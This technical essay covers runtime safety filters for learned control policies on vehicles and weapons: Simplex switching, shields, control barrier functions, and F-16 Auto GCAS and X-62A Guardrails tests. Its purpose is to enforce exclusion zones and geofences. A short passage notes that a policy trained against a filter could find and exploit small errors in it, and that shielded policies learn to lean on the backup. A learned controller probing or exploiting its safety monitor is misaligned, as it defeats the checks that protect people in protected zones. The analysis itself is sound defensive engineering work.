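Fixed rules can do harm too. In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues compared a learned safety check, which forecast each patient's blood sugar, with fixed rules based on simple thresholds. The fixed rules often did worse than no check because they corrected high blood sugar too strongly and then had to correct the low that followed. The learned check increased the time patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range by as much as 14 percentage points. A fixed rule that steers a vehicle might overshoot in the same way, though one that withholds fire can't.

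The greater weakness of fixed zones is still that they miss unlisted hospitals and people. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 protected people and places, and accurate zones cover 600 of them. The zones alone miss 400, while a recogniser that finds 99% of the 1,000 misses only 10, so by this count the recogniser is far better. Used together, they miss about four.

If smoke raises the recogniser's miss rate to 16%, the recogniser alone misses 160 cases. Adding the listed zones reduces the misses to 64, all outside those zones. Surrendering soldiers and families on the road are all outside the listed zones, so no second check stops the shot when the recogniser misses them.

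## Switching to a backup controller before the limit is crossed

Recognition software can add restrictions to a fixed zone, but a separate mechanism has to enforce the zone itself. An open switch in the firing circuit is enough to prevent firing. Movement has no equivalent switch, so the vehicle needs a second controller that brakes or turns when the learned policy would drive it over the boundary.

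Engineers call the usual arrangement the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

- a primary controller, here the learned policy, which nobody has verified;
- a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the vehicle out of trouble;
- a monitor, which predicts where the policy's command would lead;
- a switch, which connects one of the two controllers to the actuators.

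In each control cycle, the policy proposes a command and the monitor predicts the vehicle's state one cycle later. If that state is in the safe set, meaning that the backup could still keep the vehicle out of the zone forever, the switch passes the command unchanged. Otherwise it sends the backup's command instead. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write this as one equation:

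$$u = \begin{cases} u_\pi & \text{if } f(x, u_\pi) \in S, \\ u_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_\pi$ the policy's command, $u_b$ the backup's command, $f$ the prediction and $S$ the safe set.

The ground vehicle from the earlier calculations needs a 65 m buffer at 20 m/s. Suppose the cycle runs ten times a second, so the vehicle covers 2 m per cycle, and the policy keeps proposing 20 m/s towards the zone. At 67 m from the edge, the monitor predicts 65 m and the switch passes the command. At 65 m, it predicts 63 m, which is less than the buffer, so the backup takes over and brakes fully. The vehicle travels 10 m before the brakes take effect and another 50 m before it stops, which leaves it 5 m outside the zone according to its position reading. If that reading is off by the full 5 m the buffer allows for, the vehicle is exactly on the edge. The backup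 would not have taken over if the policy had slowed the vehicle early enough.

### Whether the vehicle can still be saved

A simpler monitor would check only whether the vehicle is about to enter the zone. If it predicts one second ahead and the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s, it triggers the switch 20 m from the edge. The vehicle covers half of that distance during the delay, crosses the edge at about 18 m/s with its brakes fully on, and stops 40 m inside the zone.

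*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to three states. The policy's command leads from the first state to the second, which is allowed, but from there both the policy and the backup lead to the third, which is forbidden. A monitor that checks only for the forbidden state allows the first command, and switching to the backup after that cannot prevent the violation.

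A longer look-ahead doesn't solve this in general, because a violation can become unavoidable even earlier than the look-ahead can detect it. For the ground vehicle, ignoring position error, a three-second look-ahead is just enough at 20 m/s, but at 40 m/s it covers little more than half the distance needed. In simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, Miller and colleagues found cases in which monitors that checked only for predicted entry into the unsafe region let the follower get too close.

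The safe set depends on both the zone and the backup controller. If the backup braked at only 2 m/s², the buffer at 20 m/s would be 115 m instead of 65 m. A more capable backup therefore gives the policy a larger safe set to operate in.

For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, an engineer can work out the safe set beforehand and store it as a formula. For an aircraft among several zones, this may be too hard, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup controller in every cycle, starting from the predicted next state. It accepts the policy's command if the simulated path avoids every zone and ends somewhere the vehicle can stay. As with position readings, the simulated points must be close enough together that the path cannot cross a zone between them. Longer simulations also accumulate more error.

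A ground vehicle can stay safe by standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle clear of every zone only until its fuel runs out, so its backup controller eventually has to land it. A one-way attack drone's backup has to steer it to the crash site that its designers chose in advance. If the backup can't do that, the drone is outside its safe set even if it is still far from any zone.

### The guarantee and its premises

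A short induction shows that the filter keeps the vehicle out of the zone. The vehicle starts in the safe set, which contains no part of the zone. In each cycle, the switch passes the policy's command only if the next state is also in the safe set. Otherwise it sends the backup's command, which keeps the vehicle in the safe set, as the set's definition requires. So the vehicle is in the safe set after every cycle.

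This argument holds even if the policy proposes the worst command in every cycle. It assumes a correct model, disturbances within a known bound, a correct state estimate, a backup that works and a switch that acts in time. The table shows what can happen to the vehicle at 20 m/s when one of these assumptions is false and its position reading is otherwise exact.

| Premise | Example of failure | Result |
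| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is correct | Wet ground reduces braking from 4 to 2.5 m/s² | The vehicle stops 25 m inside the zone |
| Disturbances stay within their bound | The bound assumes level ground, but a 10% downhill slope takes about 1 m/s² off the braking | It stops about 12 m inside |
| The state estimate is correct | The speed sensor reads 18 m/s instead of 20 | The switch acts about 10 m too late, and the vehicle stops about 5 m inside |
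| The backup works | The brakes fail | It drives on through the zone |
| The switch acts in time | An overloaded processor stretches the delay from 0.5 to 1.5 s | It stops 15 m inside |

Designers can protect against some of these failures by assuming worse conditions at design time. Hobbs and colleagues describe models that include a disturbance term, with the requirement that the system stay safe under every disturbance up to a stated size. If the guaranteed braking is 2.5 m/s², the buffer at 20 m/s is 95 m, and the vehicle stops in time on wet ground. The extra 30 m then applies on dry ground too, unless a reliable sensor can distinguish wet ground from dry. A larger buffer doesn't help if the brakes fail completely.

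The premises can also fail together. If the monitor and the policy share a satellite receiver, one false signal can both lead the policy towards the zone and stop the monitor from switching to the backup controller, so the monitor needs the separate inertial estimate described earlier.

The guarantee is useful for weapons whose software changes often because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the primary controller. A new policy may need a new performance assessment, but the proof about the zone still applies as long as the vehicle, its sensors and the backup stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter is meant to increase confidence in safety and doesn't make it reasonable to attach just any controller. If the policy keeps the vehicle at the boundary all day, a brake failure is much more likely to happen when the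 vehicle needs its brakes.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a backup

Full braking is easy to analyse. A manoeuvre that gets several aircraft out of each other's way is much harder, and a proof that it always works may be out of reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation:

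1. The policy proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which may also be an unverified neural network, adds further commands to make a complete plan that starts with the policy's command.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is allowed and the system would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and sends the first command. If it rejects the plan, or the simulation takes too long, it sends the next command from the plan it accepted before.

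The system must start with a stored safe plan. After that, the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the two controllers propose, as long as the module's check is correct. The proof therefore relies on an assumption about the simulation used in that check instead of one about the backup controller.

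They tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that started evenly spaced around a circle. The primary controller sent each aircraft straight across, so they would have collided in the middle. The second controller used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. These networks handle two aircraft at a time, so each aircraft ran them once for each of the others and followed the advice about the closest one. The first stored plan was for all the aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. The module required a horizontal separation of 1,500 feet (457 m) and chose a course of action every two seconds.

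| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the decision module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours. The decision module let them fly straighter because it intervened only when it had to. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

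These are strong results for a design built from two unreliable controllers, but they come from a simulation in which the module's model was exactly right. At 807 feet per second, a gust would erase a margin of half a foot, so a real system would need a buffer for disturbances. Mehmood and colleagues did include such errors in a second case study, with seven simulated ground robots. The module took about two milliseconds to calculate every position the robots might reach.

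Computing time matters more for the aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation of each aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If one laptop had to simulate all 15 in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second cycle, which is probably too little for a complete plan. A faster program might solve this. The system follows its stored plan until the check finishes, so slow computing makes it more cautious but not unsafe.

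### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since autumn 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now. It compares this path with stored terrain heights plus a buffer, and takes over when the two meet. Like the ground vehicle's monitor, it tests whether the backup can still save the aircraft, but it uses terrain data instead of a zone map.

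The designers had to make the system act late enough that it would not interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said in a later study that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. An exclusion zone with too large a buffer has the same problem.

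Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This save shows that a monitor, a switch and a preplanned manoeuvre can work on a fast aircraft outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about learned policies. Pilots rarely fly at the ground, so the backup seldom has to act, whereas a policy that has learned to take the shortest route may fly up to the edge of a zone on every flight. Auto GCAS also does not act during landing or refuelling, when a subsystem it depends on has failed, or when the pilot has switched it off. These exceptions make sense when a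 false alarm could kill the pilot, but they would leave a hard exclusion zone unenforced in each of those cases.

The F-16 system avoids only the ground, and a weapon may need several backups at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an architecture with separate monitors and recovery manoeuvres for the ground, other aircraft and a geofence. It responds to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If the aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross the geofence, it may cross the geofence while pulling up. An integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify. With separate backups, designers can keep the geofence a hard limit only by making its buffer wide enough to contain the ground recovery.

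### Giving control back

The backup's command replaces the policy's within one cycle, so a vehicle cruising at 20 m/s abruptly brakes as hard as it can. This wears its parts and may throw a load or a passenger forward. On a moving gun platform, it would also disturb the aim, so the release permission should probably stay off until the vehicle is steady. Some filters correct the policy's commands gradually instead of replacing them.

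Returning control to the learned policy too soon can also cause trouble. After a moment of braking, the vehicle may be just inside the safe set again. If the switch returns control at once, the policy speeds up and the backup has to brake again. Engineers call this rapid alternation chatter. It doesn't break the guarantee, because the monitor still checks every command, but the vehicle lurches along the boundary and makes little progress.

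The condition for returning control to the learned policy is usually stricter than the condition for taking it away, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) used distance to obstacles as the test for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup took over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 m from an obstacle. This distance was the sum of the 0.2 m the rover needed to stop at its maximum braking of 1.6 m/s², a required clearance of 0.2 m, and 1 cm to allow for gaps between the sensors. The policy regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which ruled out another takeover for several steps.

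The rover's backup had to stop it, turn it towards a clear direction and drive off, because an obstacle would still block the rover after it stopped. The 20 m/s vehicle also needs a backup that can drive it away. If its backup only brakes, the vehicle stays out of the hospital but never completes its route, because it stops at the edge of the zone and every forward command from the policy is refused.

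### Shields for discrete choices

Some policies choose from a list of actions, such as "left", "right" or "straight on", instead of setting a steering angle. A filter for such a policy is often called a shield. It can remove the forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so the policy picks the highest-scoring action that remains.

Suppose a vehicle moves along a road of squares at up to three squares per step. Before each move, the policy chooses "faster", "hold" or "slower", which raises the speed by one, keeps it the same or lowers it by one. The vehicle is travelling at two squares per step and has five free squares before the zone.

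| Choice | New speed | Free squares left after the move | Squares needed to stop | Does the shield allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | No |
| Hold | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Slower | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The shield blocks "Faster" while the vehicle still has room to stay out of the zone. That choice would leave the vehicle two squares short of the zone, so a check of only its next position would allow it. But even if the vehicle then slowed down at every step, it would use both free squares in the next move and enter the zone in the one after.

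The table for this road is easy to fill in by hand. For a larger problem, a program starts with all possible states and deletes those inside a zone. It then deletes every state in which each available action could lead to a deleted one, allowing for the worst move by the wind or by other vehicles. It repeats this step until nothing is left to delete. The remaining states form the safe set, and each has at least one permitted action.

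This amounts to solving a game against the surroundings. It requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computing, as Miller and colleagues note. A map one kilometre square, divided into one-metre squares, with 36 headings and 20 speeds, already has 720 million states. Target selection is much simpler. The shield deletes every candidate target for which the effects of an attack could reach a protected zone, and it never deletes the option to attack nothing.

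### Policies that lean on the filter

Developers can leave a filter in place during training to protect expensive hardware from the policy's mistakes. But the policy may then never learn the consequences of those mistakes. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps moving its base. They trained policies with two standard algorithms for a million steps each.

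In one version, which imitates how some shields work in training, the filter replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the algorithm learned from the replacement as though the policy had chosen it. In the other version, the algorithm learned from the policy's own unrecoverable action, with a large penalty, and safe actions then ended the run.

Phan and colleagues then ran each policy from 1,000 random starting positions and stopped a run at the first unrecoverable action. The policies trained on replacement actions took such an action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 of the 500 steps on average, while the penalised policies never did. The result was the same when the filter chose its replacements at random from the safe actions, so the particular backup did not cause the failures.

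With the filter connected, the first kind of policy would still have been safe, but only because the backup would have taken over almost constantly, and all five premises would have had to hold each time. The experiment covers one small system, and other ways of training with a filter may do better. Still, it gives developers a good reason to penalise the command the policy proposed, even when the filter blocks it, and to count how often the backup takes over.

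The rover experiment suggests that policies can also improve in service. Whenever the backup was driving, a training program updated the policy using the actions the policy would have taken. Before these updates, the policy by itself made an unrecoverable move in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it made such a move in eight runs and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The switch is still needed because of the eight remaining runs. Miller and colleagues similarly say that a policy that depends on a shield during training needs it for as long as the policy is in use.

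## Correcting commands with control barrier functions

A switching filter passes every command until the last safe moment, then switches fully to the backup manoeuvre. A filter can instead intervene earlier and change each command only as much as safety requires. This requires a measure of the remaining safety margin, which a control barrier function provides.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

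$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where the designer chooses the positive constant $\gamma$. The condition limits how fast the remaining room may shrink. With $\gamma$ = 0.2 per second, a vehicle with $h$ = 30 m may lose at most 6 m of it per second. At 3 m it may lose 0.6 m per second, and at zero it may lose nothing.

To see why this keeps the vehicle in the safe set, multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiate:

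$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\gamma t}\right) = \left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h\right)e^{\gamma t} \ge 0.$$

The product $h(t)\,e^{\gamma t}$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ per second, a vehicle that starts with a 30 m margin still has at least 11 m after five seconds and 4 m after ten, and the margin never reaches zero.

The proof assumes that a permitted command always exists. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, a 2026 paper on controller design, includes this requirement in its definition, so $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state has an available command that satisfies the condition. The signed distance $d$ to a zone usually doesn't meet this requirement. If the policy controls acceleration, $d$ shrinks at the current speed $v$ whatever the policy commands at that instant. The condition then becomes a speed limit, $v \le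 \gamma d$, and a vehicle above the limit can't slow to it instantly.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind. Their theory allows other increasing functions in place of $\gamma h$, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often use the linear form.

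### A vehicle heading for a zone

Let $d$ be the distance left after the fixed margins, $v$ the speed towards the zone, $a$ the braking limit and $u$ the commanded acceleration. The vehicle from the earlier buffer calculation needs 15 m for position error and reaction delay at 20 m/s, so $d$ = 80 m means that its sensors put the edge 95 m away. Subtracting the braking distance gives

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

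Since $d$ falls at the rate $v$ and $v$ changes at the rate $u$,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v\,u}{a}.$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for $u$ gives

$$u \le -a + \frac{a\gamma h}{v}.$$

At $d$ = 80 m, $v$ = 20 m/s, $a$ = 4 m/s² and $\gamma$ = 0.2 s⁻¹, $h$ is 30 m and $u$ may be at most −2.8 m/s², so the vehicle must already brake at 70% of its limit. A switching filter would still let the policy accelerate, because the vehicle could travel another 30 m before it had to brake fully.

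If the policy keeps commanding full speed, the barrier filter slows the vehicle to about 6 m/s after five seconds, with 15 m left. After ten seconds, it is moving at less than 1 m/s with 4 m left. The vehicle never brakes harder than about 2.9 m/s².

The choice of $\gamma$ decides how early the filter acts:

| $\gamma$ (per second) | Distance $d$ at which the filter starts to slow a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s | Limit on $u$ at $d$ = 80 m |
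| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 250 m | −3.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 150 m | −2.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 90 m | −1.0 m/s² |
| 1 | 70 m | +2.0 m/s² |
| 5 | 54 m | No practical limit |

As $\gamma$ grows, the filter behaves more like a switch that acts at 50 m. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, where they explain that filters that use only a safe set typically intervene at its boundary, while a barrier function lets the designer tune the intervention. A low $\gamma$ gives a smooth ride but slows the vehicle where it could still safely drive fast. The filter limits only speed towards the zone, so it doesn't slow a vehicle driving parallel to the edge.

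The formula also works for a gun turret, with angles in place of distances. Suppose a turret is 20 degrees from a forbidden arc, turns towards it at 40 degrees per second and can slow down by at most 80 degrees per second each second. It needs 10 degrees to stop, which leaves a margin $h$ of 10 degrees. With $\gamma$ = 1 per second, it has to slow down by at least 60 degrees per second each second. The formula does the same job in software as the metal cams of a naval limit stop, as long as the vehicle beneath the turret isn't turning too.

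### The nearest permitted command

The filter usually has many permitted commands to choose from. It takes the one nearest to the policy's command $u_\pi$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. This is a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. The constraint is linear because, for most vehicles, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. Computers can solve small programs of this type many times a second.

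With a single command, the answer is simple. In the example above, the filter passes a command of −3 m/s² unchanged and replaces +1 m/s² with −2.8 m/s².

When the policy outputs two commands, the filter can correct the one that affects the zone and leave the other unchanged. Suppose a rotorcraft approaches a long, straight boundary and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards it and 2 m/s² along it. If the acceleration towards the boundary can be at most −2.8 m/s², the nearest permitted command is −2.8 m/s² towards it and 2 m/s² along it. With several zones, the program has one constraint per zone.

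Which command is "nearest" depends on the units. A road vehicle's commands are a steering rate and a force, and the designer has to decide how many newtons of braking count as much as one degree per second of steering. If the designer weights changes in steering heavily, the filter mostly brakes. Yu and Scheidegger call this a modelling choice, and the proof holds whatever weighting the designer chooses.

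The filter also doesn't plan. If a rotorcraft's target lies directly behind a circular zone and the policy keeps steering straight toward the target, the nearest permitted command eventually becomes a hover at the zone's edge, and the rotorcraft stays there until its battery runs low. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit. In these cases the aircraft stays out of the zone but fails its mission.

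### Flight tests on an F-16

An aircraft can't brake to a halt at a boundary, so its barrier function is harder to write down. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute it in flight. Their filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path gives $h$, as long as the aircraft completes the turn. If the turn would cross the geofence, $h$ is negative.

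A quadratic program would also need to know how this $h$ changes with each of the model's eight state variables, and that takes a lot of computing. Guardrails avoids it by mixing the pilot's command $u_\pi$ with the backup's command $u_b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_\pi + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

The positive constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the backup gains control. In an example with the ground vehicle, $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre, the policy commands +1 m/s² and the backup brakes at 4 m/s². The mixed command is +0.75 m/s² at $h$ = 30 m and −0.84 m/s² at $h$ = 10 m, and at $h$ = 0 the backup has full control. Unlike the quadratic program, the mixture changes a command near the boundary even if the command was already safe.

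The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to run experimental control software. The five flights, in September 2024, covered 14 test points. Singletary and colleagues told the pilot to try to break the limits. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Earlier work, such as *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used simulation.

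| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot), 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filtered command stayed in range, but the measured value overshot by fractions of a g |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between the limits but bobbed up and down near the floor |
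| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, and the load factor again overshot slightly |

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but by the strict definition of a hard constraint, the aircraft broke its load-factor limit. Guardrails enforced that limit by capping the commanded value at 4 g rather than with a barrier function. This assumed that the aircraft would approach the commanded value without exceeding it, but it did exceed it. A lower cap or a better model of the actuators would fix this. Exceeding the limit by a fraction of a g did no harm here, but a similar error in position could put an aircraft inside a forbidden zone, so the buffer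 has to cover such errors.

The aircraft bobbed near the floor because the backup pushed it up, the filter returned control to the pilot, and the pilot pushed down again. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit. Designers of an uncrewed weapon would have no such reason to use a weaker backup.

A human pilot flew all 14 test points, and none used a learned policy. The aircraft can fly under a neural network. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes dogfights in which machine-learning agents had control and safety pilots could disengage them. AFRL also took part in 12 flight tests with AI agents on the X-62A in December 2022. These flights were separate from the Guardrails tests.

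The proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from, so a pilot trying to cross the fence is a fair test of whether the filter can turn the aircraft away. But a neural network can reverse its command in every control cycle, much faster than a pilot can move a stick, and rapid reversals would make the filter depend more on the actuator model, which had already proved inaccurate. A policy trained against the filter could also find small errors in it over millions of simulated runs, while the pilot had only minutes. Even if the 14 test points had been a random sample of all situations, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% (at 95% confidence).

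The tests are therefore good evidence that this method can enforce a geofence on a fast aircraft, but only indirect evidence that it works with learned controllers. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combines a learned policy with a filter on uncrewed aircraft. Recent X-62A flights have also combined third-party autonomous software with safety constraints, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, so a direct test with a learned controller may come soon.

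As with Auto GCAS, the pilot could override Guardrails, and ended one of the tests by taking over.

### Road vehicles in simulation

Yu and Scheidegger's geofence for road vehicles uses the quadratic program. The filter predicts the signed distance to the fence 0.3 seconds ahead, so that the distance depends on the command, and requires it to be at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the present distance. Their best setting for one car, $\gamma$ = 0.45, corresponds to about 2 per second in the notation used above. This is ten times the value in the braking example, so the filter acts late.

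The predictions come from a physical model of the car that a neural network corrects, so the learned part of the study is the vehicle model, not the driver.

The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 397 scenarios for an electric Audi and 258 for a petrol Lincoln. The main score, which is 1 for a perfect filter, measures both whether the filter intervened in the right cases and whether the car then stayed within bounds.

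| | Audi | Lincoln |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score | 0.935 | 0.922 |
| Needless interventions, as a share of safe cases | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Median closest distance to the fence | 0.47 m | 0.36 m |
| Score with a simple physical model and no neural network | 0.850 | 0.832 |

The neural network helped, but both cars still crossed the fence in some scenarios. The Lincoln had 160 safe scenarios and 98 in which it would have crossed the fence without help. If each scenario counts once, its score of 0.922 with eight needless interventions implies that roughly four to seven of the 98 still ended in a breach. The number is about four if the filter intervened in all of the scenarios that ended in a breach, and about seven if it intervened in none of them.

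The filter did much worse when it could only brake, with the best Audi model's score falling from 0.935 to 0.603. The short look-ahead is probably the cause. If a car drives straight at the fence at 15 m/s, the rule begins to act 10 m away, but even hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 14 m. The car can't stop in time at that point, though steering can sometimes still save it. The problem is again that the signed distance leaves out the distance needed to stop.

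Raising $\gamma$ from 0.45 to 0.60 lowered the Audi's score to 0.803 and its median closest distance to 12 cm. Yu and Scheidegger describe low values of $\gamma$ as more permissive, but their formula and these figures indicate that high values are.

Their quadratic program also contains a slack variable, so the fence is mathematically a soft constraint with a heavy penalty. If the program finds no solution, the car brakes fully. But with unlimited slack there is always a solution, so this fallback presumably runs only when the solver itself fails. On a weapon, it would be safer to trigger the fallback whenever the slack is above zero.

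Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that they have no formal proof that a permitted command will always exist, and that tyres and slippery roads may affect a real car more than their model allows for. They plan to test a physical vehicle in winter conditions.

### Hazards outside the filter

An aircraft can be unsafe even if its filter is correct. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A filter uses barrier functions and a quadratic program to keep the wingman away from the other aircraft and inside a geofence. A separate monitor checks quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

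They drew a diagram of all the signals between the people and components. For each signal they analysed, they asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, early, late, too long or too short. The filter addresses two of the six hazards they listed: flying too close to another aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. The other four are loss of control, manoeuvres violent enough to hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft, loss of the test data, and failure to carry out the planned operations.

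The analysis also found ways in which the filter could fail at its own two tasks, or cause a new danger while performing them:

| What goes wrong | Proposed safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| The filter steers the wingman into the other aircraft's jet wash, and it loses control | The safety pilot watches for this, because the filter has no information about jet wash |
| The other aircraft reports a wrong position | Both aircraft check whether the report is plausible |
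| Someone enters the geofence wrongly | The software checks the values, and the display makes the units obvious |
| The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots | Both components follow one agreed format |
| The calculation takes too long | The filter must finish within part of each control cycle |
| The filter finds no safe command | It alerts the pilot |
| The crew switch the filter off and back on when the aircraft is already outside the fence | The software warns them before they switch it on |

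A filter may not cover every hazard. To avoid jet wash, Hobbs and colleagues wanted the wingman to stay 50 feet from the path the other aircraft had flown in the last minute, but they made this a soft constraint. The network would learn it through penalties in training, and only the pilot would enforce it in flight.

A large share of the safeguards involve the safety pilot, and an uncrewed weapon doesn't have one. Designers would have to replace "Alert the pilot" with an automatic response, such as withdrawing release permission and handing control to a verified backup controller. They would also have to remove the crew's ability to switch the filter off and change its settings. The analysis is useful as a list of failures that a proof about $h$ doesn't cover, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and it was written before anyone had flown the test.

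### Where the guarantee ends

The barrier filter relies on the same assumptions as every other filter, such as a correct state estimate and working brakes, but it can also fail in ways specific to it.

**No permitted command.** In the earlier example of conflicting limits, an ambulance close behind limited a vehicle's braking to 2 m/s². If the ambulance is still close behind when $d$ = 80 m, the barrier condition requires at least 2.8 m/s², so the program has no solution, even though $h$ is still 30 m. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the condition would require only 1 m/s², but this only postpones the conflict. Stopping from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 100 m, and only 80 m are left, so no value of $\gamma$ allows the vehicle to satisfy both limits all the way to a stop. For systems with linear equations, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* gives conditions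 for identifying in advance the conflicts that no such tuning can remove, for which the designer has to rank the constraints.

**Saturated actuators.** Suppose the designer assumed braking of 4 m/s², but the ground is wet and the brakes deliver only 2.5. With a switching filter, this error took the 20 m/s vehicle 25 m into the zone. A barrier filter with $\gamma$ = 0.2 starts braking so early that, on a steady approach at 20 m/s, it never commands more than about 2 m/s², and the vehicle stops in time. At 40 m/s, however, it commands up to 3 m/s², which is more than the wet brakes can deliver, and the vehicle overruns its margin by more than 10 m. A low $\gamma$ therefore hides some errors at low speed but does not remove them.

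*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses what happens when the real system departs from the model's equations. If a gust pushes $h$ below zero, $-\gamma h$ becomes positive, so the barrier condition requires $h$ to rise again, which steers the system back towards the safe set. This works only if the system has enough spare control capacity. At $h$ = −10 m and 20 m/s, the ground vehicle would have to brake at 4.4 m/s², which is more than its brakes can do. For an exclusion zone, returning to the safe set is also worse than never leaving it.

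**A learned barrier function.** When nobody can derive $h$, developers may train a neural network to approximate it. The network must get the slope of $h$ right as well as its value, because the condition uses $dh/dt$. If the network is never wrong by more than 10 cm but its error ripples once per metre of distance, then at 20 m/s the ripple changes the computed $dh/dt$ by up to 12.6 m/s. The limit on $u$ in the main example then swings between about −5.3 and −0.3 m/s², so the filter requires more than full braking at one moment and almost none half a metre later.

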